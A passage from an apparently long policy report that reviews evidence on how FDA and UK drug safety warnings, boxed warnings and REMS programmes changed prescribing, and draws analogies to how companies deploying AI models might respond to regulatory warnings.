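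| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency and outside checks | The government, in an emergency | The sponsors announced no duties for them; states may go further |

The three sponsors released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. They had said in November that they were still seeking comments from experts, so the bill's terms may change before they introduce it.

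## Boxed warnings on antidepressants, montelukast and other drugs

Doctors can usually ignore the FDA's boxed warnings, which appear inside a black border on a drug's label. They can also ignore most safety advisories, which regulators issue in letters, website alerts and bulletins, sometimes years before changing a label. Prescription records show how often doctors do so. The 2026 conditions on AI models, by contrast, are binding.

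### The average effect of a warning

A 2012 systematic review covered 49 studies of the FDA's risk communications. Some communications had strong, immediate effects, but many had delayed effects or none. When the FDA asked doctors to monitor patients more closely, doctors generally prescribed the drug less but increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often changed the treatment of other groups. Repeated warnings reduced new use more than continuing use. The studies covered only 16 drugs or drug classes, and a third of the studies concerned antidepressants.

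*Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) covers 24 advisories that regulators in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US issued between 2009 and 2015. The researchers screened 128 advisories and selected these 24 by fixed criteria, whether or not anyone had already studied them. For each drug, they used data from the 24 months before the advisory to forecast prescriptions, then compared the forecast with actual prescriptions over the 11 months after the month of the advisory. From this difference they subtracted the corresponding difference in a country without the advisory or, for ten of the drugs, in an earlier period. For example, if prescriptions were 8% below the forecast after an advisory and 2% below it in the comparison country, the estimated effect would be a fall of 6 percentage points.

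After the twenty advisories that did not concern dosage, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%). The individual results varied far more than chance could explain. Prescriptions fell by more than 10% after five of these advisories, but by less than 5% or not at all after twelve. Before adjustment for the comparison groups, the results ranged from a 29% fall for pioglitazone, a diabetes drug linked to bladder cancer, to a 5.5% rise for methylphenidate, a treatment for attention deficit disorder.

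The four advisories about dosage had no clear average effect. After the FDA's 2013 advisory on zolpidem, a sleeping pill, doctors moved towards lower strengths, as the agency had advised. But the quantity dispensed also rose, and the total amount of the drug was about 18% higher than expected. Measuring only tablet strength would have made the advisory look successful.

Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues found much larger effects in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK* (2020). They collected 40 published studies of 25 British communications and re-analysed those with enough data.

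| Type of communication | Average change in targeted prescribing after 12 months |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the product | −78% |
| Restricted or changed indication (approved use) | −34% |
| "Be aware" message with no specific recommendation | −11% |
| Any communication sent by direct letter | −47% |
| Any communication sent in a drug bulletin | −13% |

Prescribing of substitute drugs rose by 28% on average, so some of the fall in targeted prescribing reflected a change of drug.

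The two teams chose their warnings differently, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. Of the 40 British studies, 26 covered only four drug classes, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study of a warning that had no effect. Morrow and colleagues excluded any advisory that had another intervention, such as a repeat warning, within six months of it, so their 6% is the better estimate for an ordinary advisory issued on its own. The larger British figures indicate what a regulator can achieve by restricting a drug's use and writing to every prescriber.

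### Montelukast: new and continuing use

In March 2020, the FDA announced a boxed warning about possible psychiatric side effects of montelukast, which had been on the American market for 22 years. The agency had already issued alerts in 2008 and 2009, and studies conflicted on whether the drug caused the effects. It advised doctors to decide case by case whether to prescribe montelukast for asthma. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* tracked about 590,000 to 750,000 commercially insured asthma patients a month from October 2017 to December 2022.

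Before the warning, 5.8 of every 1,000 patients not already using the drug started it each month. Afterwards the rate fell at once by 1.7 and stayed at the lower level:

1.7 ÷ 5.8 = 29%

Continuing use changed much less. The researchers measured it as the share of all patients with a current supply of the drug, which also includes recent starters. It did not fall immediately, but it began to decline by 0.7 per 1,000 patients a month. From a baseline of 160.0 per 1,000 it reached 151.7 in December 2022, 33 months after the announcement:

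(160.0 − 151.7) ÷ 160.0 = 5%

The 5% figure compares use with its level at the start of the study. Use may have been rising by 0.2 per 1,000 a month before the warning, although this could have been chance. If that trend had continued, use would have reached about 172 per 1,000 by the end of 2022. Actual use was about 12% below that, which is still less than half the fall in new use.

Some of the gap is simple arithmetic, because a fall in the number of people starting a drug takes years to reduce the number taking it. About 840 of every 1,000 patients were not taking montelukast, so roughly 4.9 per 1,000 started each month. For use to stay steady at 160, about as many must have stopped, or 3% of users a month. If starts fall by 29% and the stopping rate does not change, use after 33 months should be

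160 × (0.71 + 0.29 × 0.97³³) ≈ 131 per 1,000

Actual use was about 152. The estimate is crude, because many people take the drug on and off, and the study counted someone as a new user only after a full year without it. Still, the fall in new use is more than enough to explain the whole decline. The figures show no sign that existing users stopped taking the drug faster than before.

Some patients and doctors who kept using montelukast may not have known about the warning. Others had seen no psychiatric effects themselves and thought the benefits outweighed the risk. Doctors often prescribe montelukast after other treatments have failed, so stopping it may leave a patient with few options. In the rule for heeding a caveat, a continuing user has a higher burden of complying, c, and a lower estimate of the harm avoided, d.

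Companies that have built a product on an AI model are in a similar position. They have fitted their software to the model, and after several months without an incident, a new warning will seem less relevant to them. If they behave like montelukast users, a warning will have the most effect when it accompanies the approval, because every company is then still deciding whether to use the model. A warning added a year later would mainly discourage companies that haven't yet adopted it. Frequent replacement of models may help, because each upgrade forces existing users to decide again.

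The downward trend appeared in every age group, but it was more abrupt among children, whose cases had drawn particular press attention. The researchers concluded that the FDA may find it hard to aim a warning at a subgroup. Their paper also cites mixed results for other boxed warnings. Doctors prescribed fewer fluoroquinolone antibiotics after a warning about neurological effects, but a later warning about tears in the aorta made no measurable difference. Boxed warnings also had no measurable effect on prescribing of the antidepressant bupropion.

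### Antidepressants: less treatment, no visible rise in monitoring

In October 2003 the FDA advised that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. A year later it required a boxed warning on every antidepressant, and in May 2007 it extended the warning to young adults. The agency's analysis of clinical trials had found that suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.95 times as likely among young people taking the drugs as among those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely and did not ban the drugs.

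Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, studied the effects of the FDA's warnings in 11 American health plans from 2000 to 2010. They left out the five quarters when the FDA was issuing the warnings, then compared antidepressant use at the end of 2006 with the level projected from the earlier trend. The last column of the table multiplies their estimates by the number of plan members in each age group.

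| Age | Relative change in use | Change in share of people receiving an antidepressant | Fewer people treated per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% | −0.70 points | About 7,600 |
| 18–29 | −24.3% | −1.22 points | About 16,700 |
| 30–64 | −14.5% | −1.62 points | About 80,000 |

Antidepressant use fell by the largest proportion among adolescents, the group the FDA had warned about, but they made up only about 7% of the people who went without treatment. The rest were adults, including young adults, whom the FDA had not yet added to the warning. If the warnings caused the whole decline, this is an extreme case of spillover. But something else may have reduced use among adults, in which case it could also explain part of the fall among adolescents.

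The press coverage was heavy and often relied on anecdotes about children, and Lu and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the warnings. The 2007 extension of the warnings, a single additional communication, produced no further abrupt fall. After similar warnings in Europe, overall use of SSRIs, the main class of antidepressants, kept rising in the UK and fell only slightly in the Netherlands, according to *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings*.

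There is little evidence that doctors monitored patients as the FDA had asked. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) found 34 studies of the warnings, 11 of which met its standards for research design. Only one of the 11 measured monitoring for suicidal thoughts, and it found no evidence of an increase. Doctors monitored fewer than 5% of patients on the schedule the FDA recommended, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Warning labels on antidepressants could have unintended consequences*. The reviewers urged caution about this result because so few researchers have studied monitoring, HMP Global Learning Network reported.

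Not starting a drug is easier for a doctor than monitoring the patient, because monitoring requires repeated appointments that someone must arrange and pay for. Similarly, a company that receives a warning calling for human review of a model's answers might drop the feature or leave the answers unreviewed. If the feature was useful, dropping it causes a loss that whoever wrote the warning may not have considered.

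### Did suicidal behaviour rise after the warnings?

Lu and colleagues also found that hospital and emergency treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, which act on the mind, rose 21.7% above the earlier trend among adolescents and 33.7% among young adults. They used these poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts because hospitals recorded the cause of injuries inconsistently. The increase was about 77 additional poisonings among 2.5 million young people. Deaths by suicide did not change in any age group.

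Seven critical letters followed in the same journal. Moore (2014), in *Antidepressants increase, rather than decrease, risk of suicidal behaviours in younger patients*, alleged four substantial flaws in Lu and colleagues' study, beginning with its use of insurance claims. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, gave the most complete critique. Lu and colleagues had reported that about 80% of such poisonings were suicide attempts, but that figure was for Canada, and the US figure in the same validation study was 67%. The proxy also missed most attempts. Two of the researchers who had validated it signed one of the letters, which cited five other data sources that showed no rise in suicide attempts or deaths.

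Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014), in *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum*, conceded that the proxy was imperfect. They had checked it in three health systems with better records and found it captured 30% to 60% of attempts, and that 62% to 80% of the poisonings among adolescents were intentional. They argued that missing many attempts would make a change harder to detect but would not create a false one. This holds if the proxy misses the same proportion throughout. If it always captures 40% of attempts, a 20% rise in attempts raises the proxy by 20%. But if the warnings made doctors quicker to suspect and record an overdose, the proxy could rise without any more attempts.

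Other results in the original study also weaken its conclusion. When Lu and colleagues counted poisonings by any drug, the increase among adolescents shrank to 13.9% and the increase among young adults disappeared. Among adolescents, the rise in psychotropic poisonings was statistically significant only for boys, even though girls' use of antidepressants had fallen more.

Some of the criticisms are weaker than others. Spielmans and colleagues objected that prescribing had levelled off rather than plummeted, changing by less than one percentage point. For adolescents, so small a change is compatible with the reported fall of 31%, because the old trend would have put about 2.25% of them on an antidepressant in a given quarter, and the fall of 0.70 points is 31% of that. For young adults, the fall exceeded one point. Spielmans and colleagues also thought it illogical that less prescribing could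 lead to more poisonings by psychotropic drugs. But according to Lu and colleagues, these poisonings mostly involve tranquillisers, so fewer antidepressant prescriptions would not necessarily make them rarer.

The later review agreed with Lu and colleagues. Soumerai and colleagues reported marked increases in poisonings and suicide deaths after mental health care declined, and Becker's Behavioral Health adds that none of the studies found a fall in suicide deaths. However, Soumerai was also an author of the 2014 study, so the review was not an independent check. Suicide has many causes, and comparisons of whole populations cannot show whether the young people who went untreated were the ones who came to harm. The evidence that the warnings increased suicidal behaviour is therefore suggestive but weak. There is much stronger evidence that they reduced antidepressant treatment in the United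 States, and no evidence that they made young people safer.

Much of the dispute is about whether the warning was accurate, which is a separate question from whether it helped. Spielmans and colleagues defend the warning using the clinical trials, and Goodman and Storch (2020) commended their critique in a commentary also titled *Duty to Warn*. Goodman had chaired the FDA advisory committee whose proceedings led to the warning. But as Lu and colleagues replied, a drug trial cannot predict how doctors will respond to a warning. Even if antidepressants increased suicidal thoughts in some young patients, the warning could have done more harm than it prevented by discouraging treatment for others.

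Regulators and psychiatrists still disagree about suicide warnings on antidepressants. The Hospitalist reported that some clinicians and researchers in the United States want the FDA to revise or remove the boxed warning. George Dawson and Pies (2026) concluded in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that the drugs protect adults overall and do not increase suicide deaths among younger people. In October, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), instead announced new and updated safety information for patients. Marshall (2026) reported in *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* that pharmacies may also stock a card about suicidal behaviour.

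### Varenicline: a warning the FDA withdrew

Varenicline helps people stop smoking and works better than nicotine replacement. The FDA approved it in May 2006. After reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour, the agency issued a first communication in November 2007, a public health advisory in February 2008 and a boxed warning in July 2009. In a large trial published in 2016, varenicline did not significantly increase psychiatric effects compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

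Desai, Good and colleagues (2019), in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use*, tracked prescriptions in the US Veterans Health Administration. In the year after the 2008 advisory, the number of patients using varenicline each quarter fell by 69%, from 32,581 to 10,182. The number using nicotine replacement rose by about 17,900, so many patients probably received a less effective treatment instead. Varenicline use was already much lower when the boxed warning was added, and it fell by a further 18.5% in the following year.

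In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, varenicline prescriptions fell by only 38% after the same advisory. The difference is probably due to how the veterans' service responded. Newspapers and members of Congress at a hearing had accused it of giving veterans a dangerous drug. It repeatedly issued its own warnings and made the FDA's advice binding on its doctors, who had to assess a patient's suicide risk before prescribing varenicline and again during treatment. Desai and colleagues could not separate the effect of these rules from that of the FDA's warnings.

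A large company could do the same with a warning about an AI model. Its compliance department might ban a use that the developer only advised caution about, especially after bad publicity. Average effects on individual doctors may therefore understate how strongly some companies would react.

Use recovered slowly after the evidence changed. Among veterans, it rose by 43% in the year after the 2016 trial, but the quarterly number of users at the end of 2018 was still only 58% of its 2008 peak. Medicaid prescriptions, however, had passed their old peak by then.

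Desai and colleagues estimated that about 20,500 veterans failed to quit smoking because they did not receive varenicline, and that this could eventually cause 454 deaths. They assumed that use would otherwise have stayed at its 2008 level, and took the rates of quitting and death from other groups of patients, so the number of deaths is highly uncertain, though some harm is plausible. The FDA had acted on early reports, which the approval trials, most of them 12 weeks long, could neither confirm nor rule out. A regulator in that position needs a plan for resolving the question quickly, because doctors will change their prescribing before the answer is known.

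### Do specific instructions work better?

In March 2004 and March 2009, British regulators warned doctors about giving antipsychotic drugs to older people with dementia. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) measured the response in 87 Scottish general practices.

| | 2004 warning | 2009 warning |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Letter marked urgent to all health professionals | Bulletin with limited circulation |
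| Advice | Do not use risperidone or olanzapine for behavioural symptoms; review patients already taking drugs of this type | Weigh the risks and benefits for each patient |
| Immediate change in share of patients prescribed an antipsychotic | −5.9 points | None |
| Change in trend per quarter | −0.54 points | −0.51 points |
| Starting treatment | Brief fall | Gradual decline |
| Stopping treatment | Brief rise | No clear change |

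Prescribing had been rising by 0.61 percentage points a quarter before the 2004 letter, then dropped at once and stayed almost level. Within one quarter, the share of patients on risperidone fell from 12.5% to 5.6%, and doctors only partly replaced it with other antipsychotics. After the 2009 bulletin, prescribing fell gradually from 18.4% to 13.5% over two years. By the model's estimates, prescribing was about 10 points below its earlier trend eight quarters after the letter and 4 points below it eight quarters after the bulletin.

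In 2004 the regulator told doctors to review existing patients, and more of those patients stopped treatment. The montelukast warning and the 2009 bulletin included no instruction to review everyone already on the drug, and doctors responded to both mainly by writing fewer new prescriptions. A regulator may therefore be able to narrow the gap between new and continuing use by asking for a review. For an AI model, this would mean telling companies to re-examine, by a set date, the products they already run on it.

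Morrow and colleagues tested the general claim and did not confirm it. They split their 20 advisories without dosage advice by whether the regulator had given explicit advice relevant to an immediate prescribing decision. Prescriptions fell by 11.1% after the 5 advisories with such advice and by 4.0% after the 15 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

This result is compatible with the Scottish one, because a comparison of 5 advisories with 15 is very imprecise. The published confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 3.2 and 3.3 points for the two averages. The 95% interval for the difference between them is then

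7.1 ± 1.96 × √(3.2² + 3.3²) ≈ −2 to +16 points

Specific advice might add nothing to the fall in prescribing, or it might add 16 points. The true difference would have to be about 13 points for a comparison of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The two studies also defined specific advice differently. Morrow and colleagues counted even advice to consider a drug's risk when prescribing, which is close to what British doctors read in the 2009 bulletin. Only one of their advisories, on the antifungal drug ketoconazole, involved a major restriction of use. By contrast, the 2004 letter named two drugs, told doctors not to use them for a common purpose and asked for a review of current patients. Morrow and colleagues devised their comparison after seeing the main results, and only one team member sorted the advisories.

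The Scottish evidence can't show how much the instructions contributed, because the 2004 warning differed from the 2009 one in delivery, wording and novelty. Several other reports on antipsychotics appeared around the time of the 2009 warning, and Guthrie and colleagues thought the warning's own effect was small at best. In the British review by Weatherburn and colleagues, when communications restricted or changed a drug's indication, prescribing fell by 42% after direct letters and 17% after bulletins. Delivery therefore seems to matter even when the type of advice is similar, although regulators may reserve letters for the most serious risks. Guthrie also co-wrote that review, which included studies of antipsychotics in dementia.

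England's experience suggests that a target can add to a warning's effect. After the 2009 warning, the English health department committed to cutting antipsychotic prescribing in dementia by two-thirds within two years, while Scotland had no policy as clear. The share of dementia patients receiving the drugs fell from 17.0% in 2006 to 6.8% in 2011 in England, and from 16.9% to 13.5% in the Scottish practices. Better record-keeping exaggerates the English fall, because the number of people with a recorded diagnosis more than doubled there, while it rose by about a third in the Scottish practices.

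## Anaemia drugs: the same risk, two groups of prescribers

Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs) are drugs that make the bone marrow produce more red blood cells. Cancer specialists gave them to patients with anaemia from chemotherapy, and dialysis clinics gave them to almost everyone with kidney failure. In March 2007 the FDA added boxed warnings for both uses. Cancer specialists largely stopped prescribing ESAs within a few years. Dialysis clinics lowered their doses only slightly at first, and made larger cuts around 2011, when Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers older Americans and most dialysis patients, changed how it paid them.

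ESAs spare patients blood transfusions, but trials found serious harms. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites pooled trials in which 7.5% of cancer patients on an ESA developed blood clots in their veins, against 4.9% of other patients. Cancer patients on an ESA also had a 10% to 17% higher risk of death. In kidney patients, the danger appeared when doctors aimed for a high red cell count. Of two large trials published in November 2006, one found potential harm from doing so and the other found no benefit.

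Doctors track anaemia by the level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, or by haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells. A haemoglobin level of 12 grams per decilitre (g/dL) corresponds to a haematocrit of about 36%.

### Advice, alternatives and pay

| | Cancer care | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Earlier death, tumour growth, blood clots | Death, heart attack, stroke, heart failure and clots when haemoglobin exceeds 12 g/dL |
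| The FDA's advice | Treat only anaemia caused by chemotherapy, and only when the chemotherapy is not meant to cure | Use the lowest dose that avoids transfusions, keep haemoglobin at 12 g/dL or below, and do not treat tiredness |
| Alternatives | Transfusion, or accepting some anaemia | A lower dose, iron or transfusion |
| Pay in early 2007 | Usually a profit on each dose, but fixed salaries at the Veterans Administration (VA) | A profit on each dose for the clinic |
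| Later paperwork | Proof of low haemoglobin for Medicare from 2007; certification and a signed form under a REMS approved in 2010 | No certification or signed form |

Cancer specialists had more reason than dialysis doctors to stop prescribing the drug, even without any difference in pay. They had been warned that it might help tumours grow, and their patients' anaemia would often ease after chemotherapy. Kidney failure is permanent, so a dialysis doctor could reduce the dose but could rarely do without the drug. Butler, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2015), in *Trends in Anemia Management in Hemodialysis Patients with Cancer*, followed 43,760 dialysis patients who also had cancer and so faced both sets of risks. Between 2000 and 2011, the share receiving an ESA in a given quarter fell only from a peak of 94.1% to 90.0%.

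Both groups normally earned more by prescribing more. Physicians' offices that gave chemotherapy got most of their revenue from drugs, according to *Impact of payment reform on chemotherapy at the end of life* (2012). ESAs supplied about 25% of dialysis facilities' profits, according to *Do Safety Warnings Change Prescribing among the US Dialysis Population?* (Thamer, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). From 2006, Medicare paid dialysis clinics the manufacturer's average sales price plus 6%, and large chains could buy at a discount.

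Some invented prices illustrate the incentive. Suppose a patient's weekly dose has an average price of $200, so Medicare pays $212, and a chain buys it for $180. The chain earns $32 a week. If it heeds the warning and cuts the dose by a quarter, it earns $8 less. If Medicare instead pays a fixed sum for the whole treatment, the same cut saves the chain $45. If Medicare refuses to pay for a dose, a provider who gives it anyway loses the full $180. Medicare began refusing to pay for the drugs for many cancer patients in 2007 and moved dialysis clinics to a fixed sum in 2011.

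### Cancer care after the warning

The payment limits for cancer patients took effect on July 30, 2007, less than five months after the boxed warning. CMS's *Erythropoiesis Stimulating Agents (ESAs) in Cancer and Related Neoplastic Conditions* (2007), the rule from the agency that runs Medicare, covers treatment only if the patient's haemoglobin is below 10 g/dL immediately before treatment. It caps the starting dose and ends payment after eight weeks if the patient has not responded. It also excludes anaemia caused by the cancer itself rather than its treatment.

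Bian and colleagues studied 45,319 patients aged 66 and over, according to The Hospitalist. The comparison group had myelodysplastic syndromes, which are bone marrow disorders that the boxed warning did not target.

| Share receiving an ESA | Before 2007 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 49–55% | 30% | 16% | 9% |
| Colorectal cancer | 35–40% | 18% | 11% | 9% |
| Lung cancer | 56–58% | 40% | 29% | 24% |
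| Myelodysplastic syndromes | 39–42% | 35% | 32% | 32% |

The comparison makes it unlikely that a general loss of enthusiasm for ESAs caused the whole fall. But it cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the payment limits, because neither applied to myelodysplastic syndromes. Hendrick, Davidoff and colleagues (2014) found that, among 28,627 Medicare patients with these disorders, ESA use began to decline in August 2007, just after the limits took effect for other patients. The decline looks like spillover from the payment rule, perhaps because doctors expected Medicare to refuse these claims too.

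Dawn Hershman, an oncologist at Columbia University, attributed most of the decline in use to Medicare's payment limits. Her team examined Medicare records for 121,169 cancer patients (Klapper, 2014). The share with at least one ESA claim rose from 12.4% in 2000 to 16.2% in 2006, then fell to 7.9% in 2008, while the share of claims that Medicare denied rose from 6.7% to 17.7%. Hershman said that use changed "down to the month" when CMS introduced the new criteria in 2008. CMS gives April 2008 as the implementation date, although the limits applied to treatment from July 2007. But in Bian's data, use among breast cancer patients had already dropped by about two-fifths in 2007, so doctors were responding to the warning, to the limits they expected, or to both.

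Insurers can reduce ESA use without a boxed warning. Lee Newcomer of UnitedHealthcare, a private insurer, told CancerNetwork that the company had spent nine months planning its own ESA policy before the FDA acted. In one of its health plans, doctors had to get approval before treatment, and use fell 30% within six months. The figure comes from an executive and has no comparison group, but a fall of that size is plausible.

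The boxed warning prompted Medicare to open the review that led to its payment limits, according to CMS's *Medicare Posts Final National Coverage Determination* (2007). The limits probably produced much of the fall in the drugs' use in cancer care, but without the warning Medicare might have imposed them later or not at all.

The benefit to patients is less clear. Bian and colleagues found little effect on hospital admissions for clots. Healio (2010) reported that ESA use in community oncology practices fell from 41.3% to 30.4% of patients after the Medicare decision, while transfusions rose from 7.6% to 8.9%. Hershman's team found no rise in transfusions, but she worried that the paperwork might deter doctors from treating patients who needed the drugs.

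### Salaried doctors at the Veterans Administration

The VA is a better test of the warning's effect alone, because its doctors earn a fixed salary that doesn't depend on ESA prescriptions or Medicare's limits.

Hoque and colleagues analysed 91,233 courses of chemotherapy at the VA between 2005 and 2012. Epoetin use fell from 22% of patients to 1%, and darbepoetin, a longer-acting ESA, fell from 11% to 1%. Use was already declining before 2007, which the researchers attribute to two trials published in 2003. Around the time of the boxed warnings there was an additional, immediate drop of 4.3 percentage points for epoetin and 3.1 for darbepoetin. These drops amount to about 20% and 31% of the total falls:

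4.3 ÷ (22 − 1) = 20%  
3.1 ÷ (11 − 1) = 31%

The warning appears to have changed behaviour where money was not at stake, although the doctors were already persuaded. There was no comparison group, so other news in early 2007 may have contributed to the change.

*End of an era for erythropoiesis stimulating agents in oncology* (Schoen, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) reports that darbepoetin use among privately insured patients rose from 12.3% in 2003 to 48.7% in 2007, then fell to 2.6% by 2012. Doctors who profited from each dose kept using more darbepoetin for years after the trials that seem to have influenced their salaried colleagues. Profit may not be the only reason. Darbepoetin was new, some of its growth probably came from replacing epoetin, and its manufacturer, Amgen, later paid large settlements over allegations that it had promoted the drug too aggressively.

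### The consent form

In February 2010 the FDA approved a REMS for ESAs in cancer care. Doctors who prescribed the drugs to cancer patients, and hospitals that dispensed them, had to become certified. Before each new course of treatment, doctor and patient also had to complete a form acknowledging that they had discussed the risks. These requirements did not apply to the use of the drugs in dialysis.

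Thamer, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients*, suggest that this form helps explain why cancer specialists responded so much more strongly than dialysis doctors. They date the form to March 2007, but according to the FDA's *Information on Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents (ESA)*, the programme began in 2010 and was not fully in force until 2011. The share of breast cancer patients in Bian's data who were receiving an ESA had already fallen to 9% by 2009, so the form cannot have caused that fall.

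The programme did not add much to the decline after it began either. *Changes in Erythropoiesis Stimulating Agent Use* (2020) used an interrupted time series analysis of claims from a large private insurer, starting a year before the programme. Over the whole period, the number of patients starting darbepoetin each month fell from 119 to 32 per 100,000 cancer patients, and the number starting epoetin fell from 82 to 34. Neither series changed significantly when the programme began, or a year later when enforcement began. The estimates are imprecise, though. For darbepoetin, the immediate change when the programme began could have been anywhere from a fall of 15 to a rise of 15 per 100,000.

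Figures on who received the drugs are stronger evidence against the form. The programme warned doctors not to start an ESA in cancer patients with haemoglobin above 10 g/dL. Before it began, 60% of darbepoetin starts and 53% of epoetin starts were in such patients. After enforcement, the shares were 57% and 46%, and neither change was statistically significant. The form ensured that doctors discussed the risks, but they could still prescribe the drug afterwards.

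Using oncology practice data that Amgen submitted, the FDA similarly concluded that the programme had "minimal impact" beyond the earlier label changes and Medicare's limits. It ended the programme in 2017. In the VA, average haematocrit at the start of treatment did fall after 2010, from 30% to 21%, but by then only about 1% of chemotherapy patients there received either drug, so that average describes a small and probably unusual group. A consent form might have achieved more in 2007, when doctors still prescribed the drugs often.

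### Dialysis after the warning

Thamer and colleagues tracked epoetin doses in Medicare dialysis patients for 30 months before and 30 months after the boxed warning. The average dose fell by 7%, from 19,486 to 18,191 units a week. Using an interrupted time series, they estimated an immediate drop of 882 units when the warning was issued, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that the warning had not influenced prescribing overall.

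That conclusion is slightly too strong. The standard error of the estimate was 774 units, so the 95% confidence interval is

−882 ± 1.96 × 774 ≈ −2,400 to +635 units a week

or from a 12% fall to a 3% rise, measured against the earlier average. A fall of about 6%, the average that Morrow and colleagues found for ordinary drug advisories, fits comfortably within this range. Medicare's spending on ESAs for dialysis patients also declined in 2008 while its spending on other injected dialysis drugs kept growing, though spending depends on prices as well as doses. The warning may have had a small effect, but nothing like the collapse in cancer care.

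The overall average also combines opposite changes. Among patients whose haematocrit was at or above 36%, the dose immediately dropped by 4,744 units, or 29% of its earlier average. Among those below 30%, it rose by 6,220 units. Doctors seem to have followed the warning's numerical limit and its advice to avoid transfusions, but not its advice to use the lowest possible dose. Even so, haematocrit was at or above 36% in 41% of monthly readings after the warning, down from 51% before.

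Non-profit clinics reduced their dose by 2,487 units, while for-profit clinics showed no significant change. It is tempting to conclude that profit made clinics deaf to the warning, but these figures are weak support for that. The standard error and p-value for the for-profit clinics imply a drop of about 650 units. The gap between the two groups is then

1,840 ± 1.96 × √(985² + 835²) ≈ −700 to +4,400 units

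which includes zero. The individual chains don't fit the pattern either. One of the two largest for-profit chains cut its dose by 2,148 units and the other did not change, while the largest non-profit chain increased its dose by 3,189 from a low starting point.

These differences suggest that company policy mattered more than individual doctors' reading of the label. Many kidney specialists approved standing orders that left anaemia treatment to managers employed by the for-profit chains, according to American Medical News (2007). A dialysis chain therefore resembles an AI deployer more closely than an individual doctor does.

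### The 2011 payment change

In January 2011 Medicare stopped paying separately for ESAs in dialysis and began covering them in a fixed payment per treatment. Dennis Cotter, a co-author of the dialysis study, had predicted in 2007 that such a change could make for-profit clinics cut their total doses by as much as half. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that ESA use in dialysis fell 31% between 2007 and the end of 2011, according to Pink Sheet's *GAO Tracks Decline In ESA Use Following Regulatory Changes* (2012). Amgen attributed a 27% fall in epoetin sales in the third quarter of 2011 to lower doses under the new payment system.

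Again, other things changed at about the same time. Medicare introduced financial incentives against keeping patients' haematocrit above 36% (Swaminathan, Mor and colleagues, 2015), and in June 2011 the FDA issued more cautious dosing advice for kidney patients. The review *Payment systems for dialysis and their effects* cites research showing that ESA use fell substantially in the United States between 2010 and 2013 but not in the other countries studied. A worldwide change in medical opinion is therefore an unlikely cause, but the FDA's new advice could still be one. The timing suggests that payment is the better explanation, because clinics reduced doses only slightly in at least the first two and a half years after the boxed warning, when they still earned more from higher doses.

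Prescribing also fell where the fixed dialysis payment did not apply. *Trends in anemia care in non-dialysis-dependent chronic kidney disease (CKD) patients* reports that ESA use among Medicare patients with kidney disease who were not on dialysis fell from 13% in 2006 to 3% in 2015. The consent form did not apply to these patients either, and the decline began when the 2006 trials appeared. *Uptake of evidence by physicians* also found an immediate drop in darbepoetin use after the FDA revised the drug's boxed warning in 2011, in both private plans and Medicare. Many of these patients could do without an ESA, so their doctors could follow the evidence more easily than a dialysis clinic could.

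How an AI deployer responds to a warning may likewise depend on whether its revenue rises with use. A company that charges customers for each document its model processes has more reason to take a warning lightly than a company paid a fixed fee.

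## Access programmes for fentanyl, isotretinoin and clozapine

The consent form for anaemia drugs recorded a conversation and left the decision to the doctor. Stricter REMS programmes stop a pharmacy from supplying a drug until a condition is met, such as a negative pregnancy test. The programmes for fast-acting fentanyl, the acne drug isotretinoin and the antipsychotic clozapine all did this, but differed in how much the pharmacy could check.

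### How a REMS works

Congress gave the FDA the power to require these programmes in 2007, after a large number of deaths associated with the painkiller Vioxx, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), a report by the health department's internal watchdog. Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the FDA can require a programme when it approves a drug, or later if new safety information makes one necessary. The manufacturer proposes and runs the programme, and normally has to assess it after 18 months, three years and seven years. It may have to include:

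- a medication guide, which is a leaflet that patients receive with the drug;
- a communication plan, under which the manufacturer tells health professionals about the risks, for example by letter;
- "elements to assure safe use", which restrict who can prescribe, dispense or receive the drug.

The FDA can require any of these six elements: special training or certification for prescribers, certification for pharmacies, dispensing only in certain places such as hospitals, evidence of safe use such as a laboratory result, patient monitoring, or enrolment of patients in a registry. It may impose them only on a drug that it would otherwise refuse to approve or would withdraw. The elements must be proportionate to the risk and must not unduly burden patients' access, especially for people who are seriously ill or live far from a clinic.

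Of the 199 programmes that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2011, 119 required only a medication guide and 32 had safe-use elements, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013). The FDA then decided that a medication guide did not always require a REMS. By May 2023, 59 of the 63 remaining programmes had safe-use elements, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*.

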